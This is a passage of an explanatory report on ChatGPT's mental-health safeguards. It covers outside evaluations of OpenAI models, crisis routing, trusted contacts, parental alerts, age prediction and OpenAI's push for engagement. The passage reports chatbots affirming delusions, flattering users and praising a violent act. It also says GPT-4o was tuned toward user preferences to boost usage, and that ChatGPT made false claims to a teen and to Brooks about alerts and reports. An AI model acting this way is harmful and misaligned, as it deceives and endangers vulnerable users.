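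The assessment also criticized chatbots for ending their replies with questions that keep the user talking. OpenAI's own sample replies also encourage users to keep talking. The reply to the man who feared aircraft includes "Let's keep talking", and the reply to a user who prefers AI to people ends by asking why conversations with ChatGPT feel easier. This may well be right for a terrified person, but it makes less sense for someone who already talks to the chatbot too much.

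Dependence was also GPT-5's weakest area in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 MIT Media Lab study by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios, each with a user whose condition worsened in stages. They ran the scenarios on four models and used a smaller OpenAI model to rate whether each reply made things better or worse.

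GPT-5 did much better than the other models, with 86.7% of its replies improving the situation on average. In one scenario, a girl who believed that a company had killed her AI companion said she had shoved her father into a table and he "went quiet". Two of the other models praised her for standing up for herself, and a third refused to help. GPT-5 asked whether her father was breathing and told her to call an ambulance.

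It scored lower on addiction (71.6%), a category that includes dependence on chatbots. It also did worse at the first signs of trouble (76.4%) than in the later stages of a crisis (above 90%). Common Sense Media also found that chatbots handle explicit danger better than hints of it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this lab had found GPT-5 "significantly improved", but the published study can't show that, because GPT-4o wasn't one of the four models it tested. The study could also miss spirals, because its simulated users followed a script whatever the chatbot said, and the judge saw one reply at a time without the earlier conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone losing touch with reality.

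*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), a Princeton-led study, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website that ordinary people use. Another company's model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT, for 20 turns per conversation, and graded each reply. Weighted by severity, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5.

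GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply, and did so more often than it pushed back. The most encouraging result is that, although both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is the opposite of the failure OpenAI had admitted in August, but 20 turns is short compared with the conversations that led to the admission.

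Kirgis and colleagues also tested the models through OpenAI's API, which most researchers use, and got quite different results from those on the website. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API. They also compared their early October results for GPT-5 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by a member of the team. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model name was the same. They present this as a warning that companies change models without notice. The timing also fits the 3 October update rather well, which would make the comparison independent evidence that the update made a large difference.

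Later models have not improved steadily on everything. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports how often three successive versions gave harmful responses to test prompts:

| Subject of the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

The paper compares these models with Ash, an AI system that scored 0.4% on the suicide prompts. Because the results could help promote Ash, the gap between Ash and OpenAI's models should be treated with caution, but there is less reason to doubt the differences among OpenAI's own models. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an earlier study of replies to people in crisis, was much more favorable to a small version of GPT-5, rating 1.23% of its replies on suicidal thoughts inappropriate or harmful. Rates like these depend so heavily on how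 hard the prompts are that only comparisons within a single test mean much.

*DelusionEval* (August 2026) is the most recent detailed test of how models respond to delusions, and it includes GPT-5.4. It is one of the few tests that use real conversations. Most use invented ones, such as the 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of behaviour.

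| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Treating the exchange as a relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations. These improvements are large. For the reasons given above, the right column to compare GPT-5.4 with is the replayed GPT-4o. Part of the gain only reversed an earlier decline. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time and was sycophantic about as often as GPT-5.4.

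The test could understate GPT-5.4's safety. Each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already steered in a harmful direction, and GPT-5.4 might have kept it from getting that far. But the main test also used at most 20 messages of history and no memory, which probably makes a model look safer than it is in daily use. An OpenAI model was the judge and matched human labels 77.9% of the time. OpenAI and Google each funded part of the research. By May 2026 ChatGPT's default was GPT-5.5 Instant, which Moore and colleagues didn't test.

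Together, the outside tests are strong evidence that OpenAI's newer models are much less likely than GPT-4o to affirm a delusion. The evidence on suicide is more mixed. In nearly every test that included long conversations, the models still did worse in them.

### Calls for comparable figures

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can audit a chatbot properly unless its maker discloses when it changes the model. They also want companies to give researchers automated access to the same system the public uses. At present, an outsider who tests GPT-5 in October can't be sure the result still holds in November.

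OpenAI is much better placed to track its models over time because it has the conversations and the classifiers. In October 2025, it promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs before each release. But it warned that its methods would keep changing and that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

There are good reasons to improve a flawed measurement, but OpenAI could still run the old method alongside the new one for a while, as statistical agencies do when they revise an index. Neither *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, nor OpenAI's next major post on the subject, in May, repeated the October estimates. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February. If 0.07% of them still showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 630,000 people a week, but the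 rate could have halved or doubled since October without the public knowing.

### Carrying warnings from one chat to the next

Even a model whose safeguards never weakened in a long conversation would miss risks that are spread over several short ones. Someone might describe suicidal feelings on Monday and open a new chat on Tuesday with a question that looks innocent by itself. The harmed users whose logs the Stanford-led team collected usually had many short chats.

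OpenAI mentioned the problem in August 2025 and announced a remedy the following May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation if the note is relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them to personalize ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much history to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

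OpenAI reported these gains in the rate of safe responses, from internal tests on deliberately difficult cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI gave no starting points for these percentages, so a 50% improvement could take a model from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The gain within single conversations also suggests that long chats still had plenty of room for improvement after the October 2025 claim of 95% reliability, although the tests and models were different.

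OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the notes themselves. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that wrongly records suicidal intent might make ChatGPT guarded with someone who is writing a novel or grieving for a friend. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes, which suggests that such mistakes don't often spoil a conversation.

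Safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has suggested that it might extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but it didn't mention delusions. The system would have no reason to write a summary about a user like Brooks, who keeps returning to a theory he has been developing with ChatGPT for weeks but never talks of hurting anyone.

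## How do crisis routing, parental controls and alerts work, and where do they fail?

Retraining and safety summaries affect what ChatGPT writes to someone in crisis. Starting in September 2025, OpenAI also added protections outside the model that can switch a conversation to a different model, display a helpline or alert another person. Most of them work only if software detects the danger first.

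Suppose that in late 2025, a woman who chose GPT-4o for its warmth tells it one night that she no longer wants to be alive.

### Detection and the switch to another model

Software scores a user's message before anyone at OpenAI can read it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and programs that recognize known files among the company's detection tools. It doesn't disclose how high a score must be to trigger a response, or how often the tools miss a real crisis.

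ChatGPT may switch a user from GPT-4o to another model if it detects acute distress. It already had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whatever model the user had picked. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to talk out of them.

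The new model still reads everything that she and GPT-4o have written. In the *DelusionEval* tests, GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o at continuing conversations that had already gone wrong, but it still sometimes affirmed the delusion. Switching models should therefore help a good deal, but the earlier conversation may still affect the new model's replies.

Many delusional spirals also don't fit the description "acute distress." Allan Brooks was elated for much of his, so a router triggered by signs of distress could easily have left him talking to GPT-4o.

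According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*, the router moved emotionally charged messages to stricter models without alerting the user, and critics called this paternalistic and opaque. Some adults were angry about the switch, and Ars Technica quoted their demand in its headline, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*.

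The complaint about secrecy is the stronger of the two, because OpenAI could easily show a short notice. Whether the switch is paternalistic depends on how often it is made by mistake. Someone in a suicidal crisis loses little by getting a more careful model, but someone grieving for a parent may find it cold to be switched to one mid-sentence. False alarms probably outnumber real crises here too, and OpenAI published no error rate with its announcement.

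### The crisis line and the break reminder

ChatGPT should also give the woman a number to call. It refers people in the United States to the 988 suicide and crisis line, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an international directory. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it trained the model to make this referral, so the referral can fail as other trained behaviour does. By May 2026, ChatGPT could also display a separate "Help is available" message with the 988 details.

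Christine Moutier, a suicide prevention specialist, told Ars Technica about a study in which 98% of callers said lines like 988 had helped them, and 88% believed the lines had averted a likely or planned suicide attempt. These figures are encouraging, but they describe people who called and provide little evidence about people who only see the number on a screen. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times.

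The company was also considering a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before they were in acute danger. It warned that this would take time.

Break reminders are simpler and don't depend on detecting a crisis. ChatGPT suggests a break during a very long session. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI made the reminders more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in the product. The company's announcements don't specify how long a session must last, or whether several short chats in a row count as one. The second omission matters because the harmed users in the Stanford-led study mostly had many short conversations. Users can also easily dismiss a reminder, particularly if they believe they have urgent work to do, such as saving the world's payment systems.

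### Trusted contacts for adults

In late 2025, ChatGPT would not have alerted anyone else to the woman's message. OpenAI had a team that reviewed conversations about harming *other* people, but the company described no equivalent process for alerting anyone to a suicidal adult.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) added one on 7 May 2026 for adults who sign up in advance. It works like this:

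1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If the automatic systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
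4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app message with the general reason and advice on how to check in. It contains no chat details.

The warning in the second step is fair to the user and may prompt her to call the friend herself, but it also gives someone who wants no interference the chance to stop typing. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, but doesn't explain in the announcement what happens if they do so while reviewers are still deciding.

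A larger weakness is that people have to enrol while they are well enough to think of it, and must have someone to name. The announcement gives no target for enrolment, and OpenAI has published no results showing whether it meets its aim of under an hour. The feature also covers only self-harm, so the brother who told Brooks that he seemed manic would have received no alert, even if Brooks had named him.

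### The privacy objection

All these alerts require software to scan private conversations, and most require a human reviewer to read some of them. When OpenAI described its reviewers in August 2025, Futurism noted that Altman had recently called for users to have the kind of privacy with ChatGPT that they have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about the effect on defence lawyers, who often write about crimes.

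For its article *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German technology site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every chat, including those of paying customers who had opted out of training. The site had received no answer when it published. OpenAI partly answered the question in its April 2026 post, where it explained that automatic systems analyse what users write "at scale". It also wrote that reviewers work in secure systems and have confidentiality duties, but it mentioned no exemption for paying customers.

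Altman's comparison with therapists allows for alerts when a life is in immediate danger, because therapists in many places may break confidentiality in such cases. But unlike patients, who know that a therapist is listening, many ChatGPT users probably don't know that a classifier scans their messages. Some who find out may stop confiding in ChatGPT without confiding in anyone else. There is no good evidence on how many people react this way.

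Trusted Contact deals with this objection better than the router, because the user agrees in advance to the alert and chooses who gets it.

### When would OpenAI call the police?

OpenAI's policy on involving the police when adults are suicidal has hardly changed. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In April 2026 it said it called the police only when a conversation indicated an imminent and credible risk to others. When users are a danger to themselves, ChatGPT tells them to seek emergency help.

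OpenAI gives privacy as its reason for not calling the police about suicidal users, but safety is also a reason. Alex Taylor's father called the police hoping for a psychiatric evaluation, and the officers shot his son. OpenAI would be sending police to someone it has never met, at an address it might not know, based only on a chat. But by not calling them, OpenAI has accepted that an adult who has no trusted contact and ignores the helpline can plan a suicide on ChatGPT without anyone else finding out.

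OpenAI's stated policy for minors went further. In September 2025, Altman told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents the company couldn't reach, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. He feared that up to 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. That figure appears to be an estimate from population statistics rather than a count, since roughly 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week and assuming that a tenth of them use ChatGPT gives about the same number.

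That month OpenAI committed to Altman's suggestion. It said it would try to contact the parents of a minor in distress and, if it couldn't, would "contact the authorities in case of imminent harm", as quoted in *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*. But when OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, it wrote that it was still working out the right process. The Decoder reported the escalation to police as already in place. In November, ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* still called the details unclear.

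On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves if their child is in immediate danger. The page doesn't describe any procedure for OpenAI to make that call.

### How parental controls work

A parent or a teenager of at least 13 can start the link by sending an invitation, which the other must accept. One parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. Either side can end the link at any time, and ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does.

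The parent can then change these settings, among others. The defaults come from OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Filter for graphic content, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Saved memories | On in most places |
| Voice mode and image generation | On |
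| Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Off |
| Study mode, which guides a student through a problem | Off |

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* page listed the default for model improvement as off. OpenAI doesn't explain on the newer version whether it changed the policy or corrected a mistake. Parents who read the old version may want to check the setting.

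Parents can't read their child's conversations or see what the child is doing, so they depend on alerts from OpenAI. The company sends one when trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or, since August 2026, signs of disordered eating. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents when it shuts down a teenager's account over conversations about violence. It added that alert after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without telling the authorities, and Altman apologized.

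None of these reasons covers delusions. A 15-year-old who became convinced, as Brooks did, that he had broken the world's encryption could discuss it with ChatGPT every evening without OpenAI telling his parents, unless he also wrote about self-harm.

For the self-harm and eating alerts, software flags a message and a person then decides whether it is serious enough to alert a parent. OpenAI accepted from the start that this would cause some false alarms, and argued in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was better to alert a parent unnecessarily than to stay silent. This rule is sensible for most families but worse for a teenager whose distress is about the parent who gets the alert. OpenAI doesn't describe how reviewers handle such cases.

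Lauren Haber Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young people, promised at the launch to contact parents "in every way we can", according to Awesome Capital (2025). Alerts go out by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI sets no time limit for them on the help page, and warns that they "are not real-time monitoring". It also says alerts may not work until a few hours after the accounts are linked, a delay the earlier page didn't mention.

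In an early test for *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, a writer for BrightCanary posed as a 13-year-old and had received no alert after more than 48 hours. BrightCanary sells software for monitoring children's phones, so it profits if parents distrust the built-in controls. One test also can't establish how often those controls fail.

ChatGPT repeatedly told the supposed child "I will NOT tell your parents", which it had no power to guarantee. It had also told Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI, when it couldn't. A chatbot has no information about what the software around it will do unless its makers provide it. If a teenager relies on such a promise and his mother then gets a text, he will probably not confide in ChatGPT again, and may not trust his mother either.

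### Teenagers whose accounts are not linked

An alert can't reach a parent who hasn't linked an account, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on how many parents have done so. Its only statement on the subject, in February 2026, was that it had seen "encouraging engagement from families".

Experience with Instagram suggests that few parents may use ChatGPT's parental controls. About 10% of parents had turned on Instagram's controls, and few of those had changed any settings, according to Firstpost's *Worried about what your kids are using ChatGPT for?*. Zvika Krieger, who used to lead responsible innovation at Instagram's owner, Meta, said that "the vast majority of parents don't use them" and that such tools do little unless the defaults are strict.

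The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for all users, that would be 150,000 teenagers. If a tenth of them had linked accounts with a parent, even a flawless alert system could reach the parents of only 15,000. This is a rough estimate, because both percentages come from other groups. Worried parents may also be more likely to link accounts, in which case alerts would reach somewhat more families.

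Determined teenagers can also avoid the controls by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in, according to Consumer Reports. OpenAI applies stricter blocking to people who aren't logged in, but parents don't receive alerts in either case.

Emily Cherkin, who advises families on screen time, told Consumer Reports that any "illusion of control" leaves parents to find and change the settings when the company should have built a safer product. She was right about the version OpenAI launched in 2025, where even the content filter for teenagers turned on only after a parent and teenager linked their accounts. OpenAI has since turned on more protections by default. Alerts to parents are harder to turn on by default, because OpenAI doesn't know who a teenager's parents are until someone tells it.

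### Guessing a user's age

Default protections for teenagers work only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers, and many children give a false birth date. In January 2026 the company began rolling out software that estimates whether an account's user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may use the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. The estimate can change over time and can override the birth date the user gave.

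The system can mistake a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it misclassifies about 12% of users under 18 as adults. At that rate, 12 million of every 100 million users under 18 would lose the teenage protections. If the system decides that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's is 18, it ends the link and the alerts stop. ChatGPT notifies the parent, and the teenager can contest the decision, but a teenager who wants fewer restrictions has no reason to.

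TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that when the system arrived, some adults were mistakenly placed in the teenage version and complained that proving their age invaded their privacy. To leave it, they must send a live selfie, a government ID or both to a company called Persona, which deletes them within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age estimate. Adults who don't verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections on.

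OpenAI gives no rate on its help page for how often adults are mistakenly placed in the teenage version, but this error could affect even more people because most users are adults. With 800 million adult users, a 2% error rate would affect 16 million.

Misclassifying fewer teenagers as adults usually means misclassifying more adults as teenagers. OpenAI has said that it will apply the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age. This is the right choice, because an adult treated as a teenager can fix the mistake with a selfie, while a suicidal 14-year-old treated as an adult may not want to correct it.

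### ChatGPT for Teens and the October 2026 tests

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these protections into one product (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The company automatically places users in it if its software estimates that they are under 18, or if they say they are 13 to 17. The chatbot is supposed to encourage breaks and avoid romantic language, emotional dependence, and any suggestion that it has feelings. Parents don't have to link an account for any of this.

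Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after the launch, and published its results on 7 October. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work.

The alerts performed worst in testing. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived within an hour, as Raj reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. Over several weeks of wider testing, the parent accounts received four alerts, some hours or days after the first clear sign of a crisis. These alerts came from older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations, according to TechRadar's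 *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), a spokesperson said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and it did not change its conclusion.

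OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts on the new accounts. A three-hour delay on the first day matters little to a family that stays linked for years, but a parent who links accounts because of something she saw that night would want to know about it. The delay can't explain why alerts from accounts with weeks of history came hours or days late, though human review may explain part of that. The published reports don't include the number of conversations on those older accounts that deserved an alert, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the four alerts.

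The institute also had clinical experts pick out 201 prompts that called for crisis resources and checked what ChatGPT offered in reply. The last column compares each change with the standard error, treating the two rounds as separate samples.

| ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 2.2 |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% | 2.1 |
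| Any medical resource | 77% | 74% | 0.7 |

The first two declines are probably real but barely exceed the usual threshold of two standard errors, and the third could easily be chance. It is safer to say that the new product was no better at referring teenagers to help than to say that it was worse. About a quarter of the replies offered no medical resource.

OpenAI countered that its own data show hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 over the same period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. Both claims could be true if OpenAI counted the separate "Help is available" message while the institute checked only the text of replies, or if real teenagers write differently from testers. Others can't check this unless OpenAI publishes its data.

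Testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it didn't move them to the teenage version. OpenAI responded that it needs several signals to decide on an age, and applies some protections in the meantime. That is reasonable, since people lie and joke about their age, but in its launch announcement OpenAI promised to automatically move anyone who states an age under 18. It may have meant the age that people give when they register.

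Some safeguards did work. ChatGPT gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm and refused sexual roleplay, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. But it still wrote as if it had moods and preferences, and it suggested breaks less often than the testers thought it should. In Chatterjee's NPR story *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work* (2026), Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist not involved in the research, said such human-like language is "not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well".

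The institute isn't neutral, since it gets part of its funding from industry and its parent organization, Common Sense Media, campaigns for regulation. But Common Sense Media doesn't reflexively oppose OpenAI. It advised the company on the original parental controls and called them "a good starting point".

Both organizations also supported Adam's Law, a California statute named after Adam Raine that the governor signed in September 2026. The law sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, and the institute reported that ChatGPT failed its tests on all three. OpenAI has until the law takes effect in July 2027 to fix these failures. Eight other states sued the company a week after the report and want courts to order changes sooner, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Eight US states sue OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT harms children*.

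## Why did pressure to increase usage return in October 2025, and what followed?

While OpenAI was building these protections, many users were asking for GPT-4o back. The company had meant GPT-5 to replace it entirely in August 2025, but users complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that the company planned to watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it.

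### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

During Altman's Reddit question session, one user told him to take such strong bonds with GPT-4o "as a measure of success". The user wrote that GPT-5 might be an upgrade but had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Sam Schechner and colleagues reported the exchange in a Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

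Some users grieved for GPT-4o when OpenAI discontinued it and offered to pay for its return, which few companies' customers do. But OpenAI's safety staff were also treating strong attachment to the chatbot as a possible sign of harm, and no one could tell from a Reddit comment whether a user's attachment was harmful. A plea for the model's return would look like demand whether it came from a novelist who liked GPT-4o's prose or a man who had stopped seeing his friends.

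Emotional attachment was probably only one reason users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. A Syracuse University researcher analysed posts from the campaign and found clear emotional attachment in around 27% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Some of the other campaigners may have been just as attached without writing about it, but many people prefer the tool they know.

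Restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers reduced the number of people exposed to it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay. But it did much less to protect the people most at risk, because anyone attached enough to pay could keep talking to it.

### Altman's October announcement

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that this meant ChatGPT could be a friend again. Users could choose its personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it, ending the ban that followed the Replika dispute.

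The word "mitigate" was defensible, since GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o. But OpenAI had updated GPT-5 for users in crisis only 11 days earlier, and it didn't publish its first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis until 13 days later. OpenAI had reduced the problem but could estimate its size only roughly, which was weak grounds for relaxing restrictions.

The personality options were a better idea than the erotica. A chatbot can be friendly and still tell someone like Allan Brooks that his formula doesn't work. But warmth and agreement are harder to separate in training if the company relies on user preferences, because people who like a warm answer often like an agreeable one too.

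OpenAI took the complaints about coldness into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The extra warmth might have contributed to those models' worse results on suicide prompts in *Beyond Simulations*, but so might any other change between the versions.

### Turley's Code Orange

In the same month as Altman's post, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent announcement to all of OpenAI's employees. He wrote that the company was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to its Slack. He also said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

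Only the phrase about competition is in Turley's own words. The rest is Hill and Valentino-DeVries's paraphrase, so he may not have used the word "safer." He may have been making an ordinary product complaint that users found GPT-5 dull, or acknowledging a trade-off between safety and growth by writing that the safer model was losing users. The reporters also describe only one of the memo's goals, and the others may have included safety.

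Even on the milder reading, the announcement put OpenAI's staff in an awkward position. They had just made the chatbot less validating, and the easiest way to make it connect with people again was to undo some of that work.

Google had released a popular image generator in August, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI had also spent the summer and autumn signing deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, and it needed revenue to pay for them. Most of that revenue would have to come from people who had not yet subscribed or signed up, so a stall in ChatGPT's growth threatened the whole company.

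### Altman's code red

People familiar with the system told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI marks the urgency of product problems with yellow, orange and red, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*. Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released a widely praised new model. This alert is easy to confuse with Turley's code orange. An earlier code orange, in the spring, had a very different purpose.

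| Alert | Purpose | What it called for |
|---|---|---|
| Code orange, spring 2025 | Understanding and fixing sycophancy | More resources for the problem |
| Code Orange, October 2025 (Turley) | Competition and ChatGPT's growth | 5% more daily active users by the end of the year, among other goals |
| Code red, December 2025 (Altman) | Improving ChatGPT against its rivals | Better speed, reliability and personalization, "better use of user signals", and an eight-week pause for side projects |

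The code red was less dramatic than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several before to focus staff on one topic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

"User signals" is the most troubling phrase in Altman's memo, because OpenAI had blamed one kind of user signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for making the April update more sycophantic. As an example of what he wanted, Altman wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena", a website where visitors put the same question to two models and pick the answer they prefer. Google's Gemini 3 had just passed OpenAI's models there.

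The Journal article in Low explains how OpenAI had climbed that leaderboard the first time. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o to produce the kind users chose. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily this way were hardly any better at science or reasoning in internal tests, yet visitors to LM Arena loved them. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

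This account may also explain why GG, the March version, was already flattering people before the April update. If engineers had been training GPT-4o on side-by-side choices all along, that training could plausibly have caused the flattery.

Futurism's reading of the memo, that OpenAI was willing to make its models more sycophantic to boost engagement, goes further than the evidence. "Better use" could mean filtering out choices that merely reward flattery, and OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. Still, Altman chose a popularity ranking as his example, and a model could rise in such a ranking without becoming more capable, as GPT-4o had.

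He also wanted more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier chats and mirror a user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature made some crises worse. Drawing on earlier chats can help someone plan a kitchen over several weeks, but it could also carry a delusional user's false belief into every new conversation.

Later that December, OpenAI's executives went ahead with GPT-5.2 after some employees asked for a delay. This only partly resembles the April decision, because the employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, and the article doesn't mention a safety objection.

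### The argument over "healthy engagement"

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". It set out the idea in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, days before the release of GPT-5. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI told users that its goals were "aligned with yours" because people whom ChatGPT really helped would keep subscribing.

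This theory fits a chatbot less well than a tool such as a spreadsheet, which people rarely open because they are lonely. Someone who can't get through an evening without ChatGPT will also return every day and keep paying. Gretchen Krueger's warning about training chatbots to keep people coming back applies here. In October 2026, eight American states went further, alleging in lawsuits that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states have not yet proved this in court.

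Counting daily users has one advantage over counting hours, in that a team can't raise the number by prolonging sessions. Each person adds one to the total however long they stay, so Brooks counted the same on a day he spent 14 hours on ChatGPT as someone who asked for a recipe. But the team still loses a daily user if he recovers and stops using the app.

A made-up example shows how little the 5% goal specifies. Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and that the average user opens it on two days out of seven. That makes 1.6 billion days of use per week, or about 229 million daily users. OpenAI would need another 80 million days of use per week to reach its goal, and it could get them in any of these ways:

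- 40 million new people start using ChatGPT about as often as everyone else.
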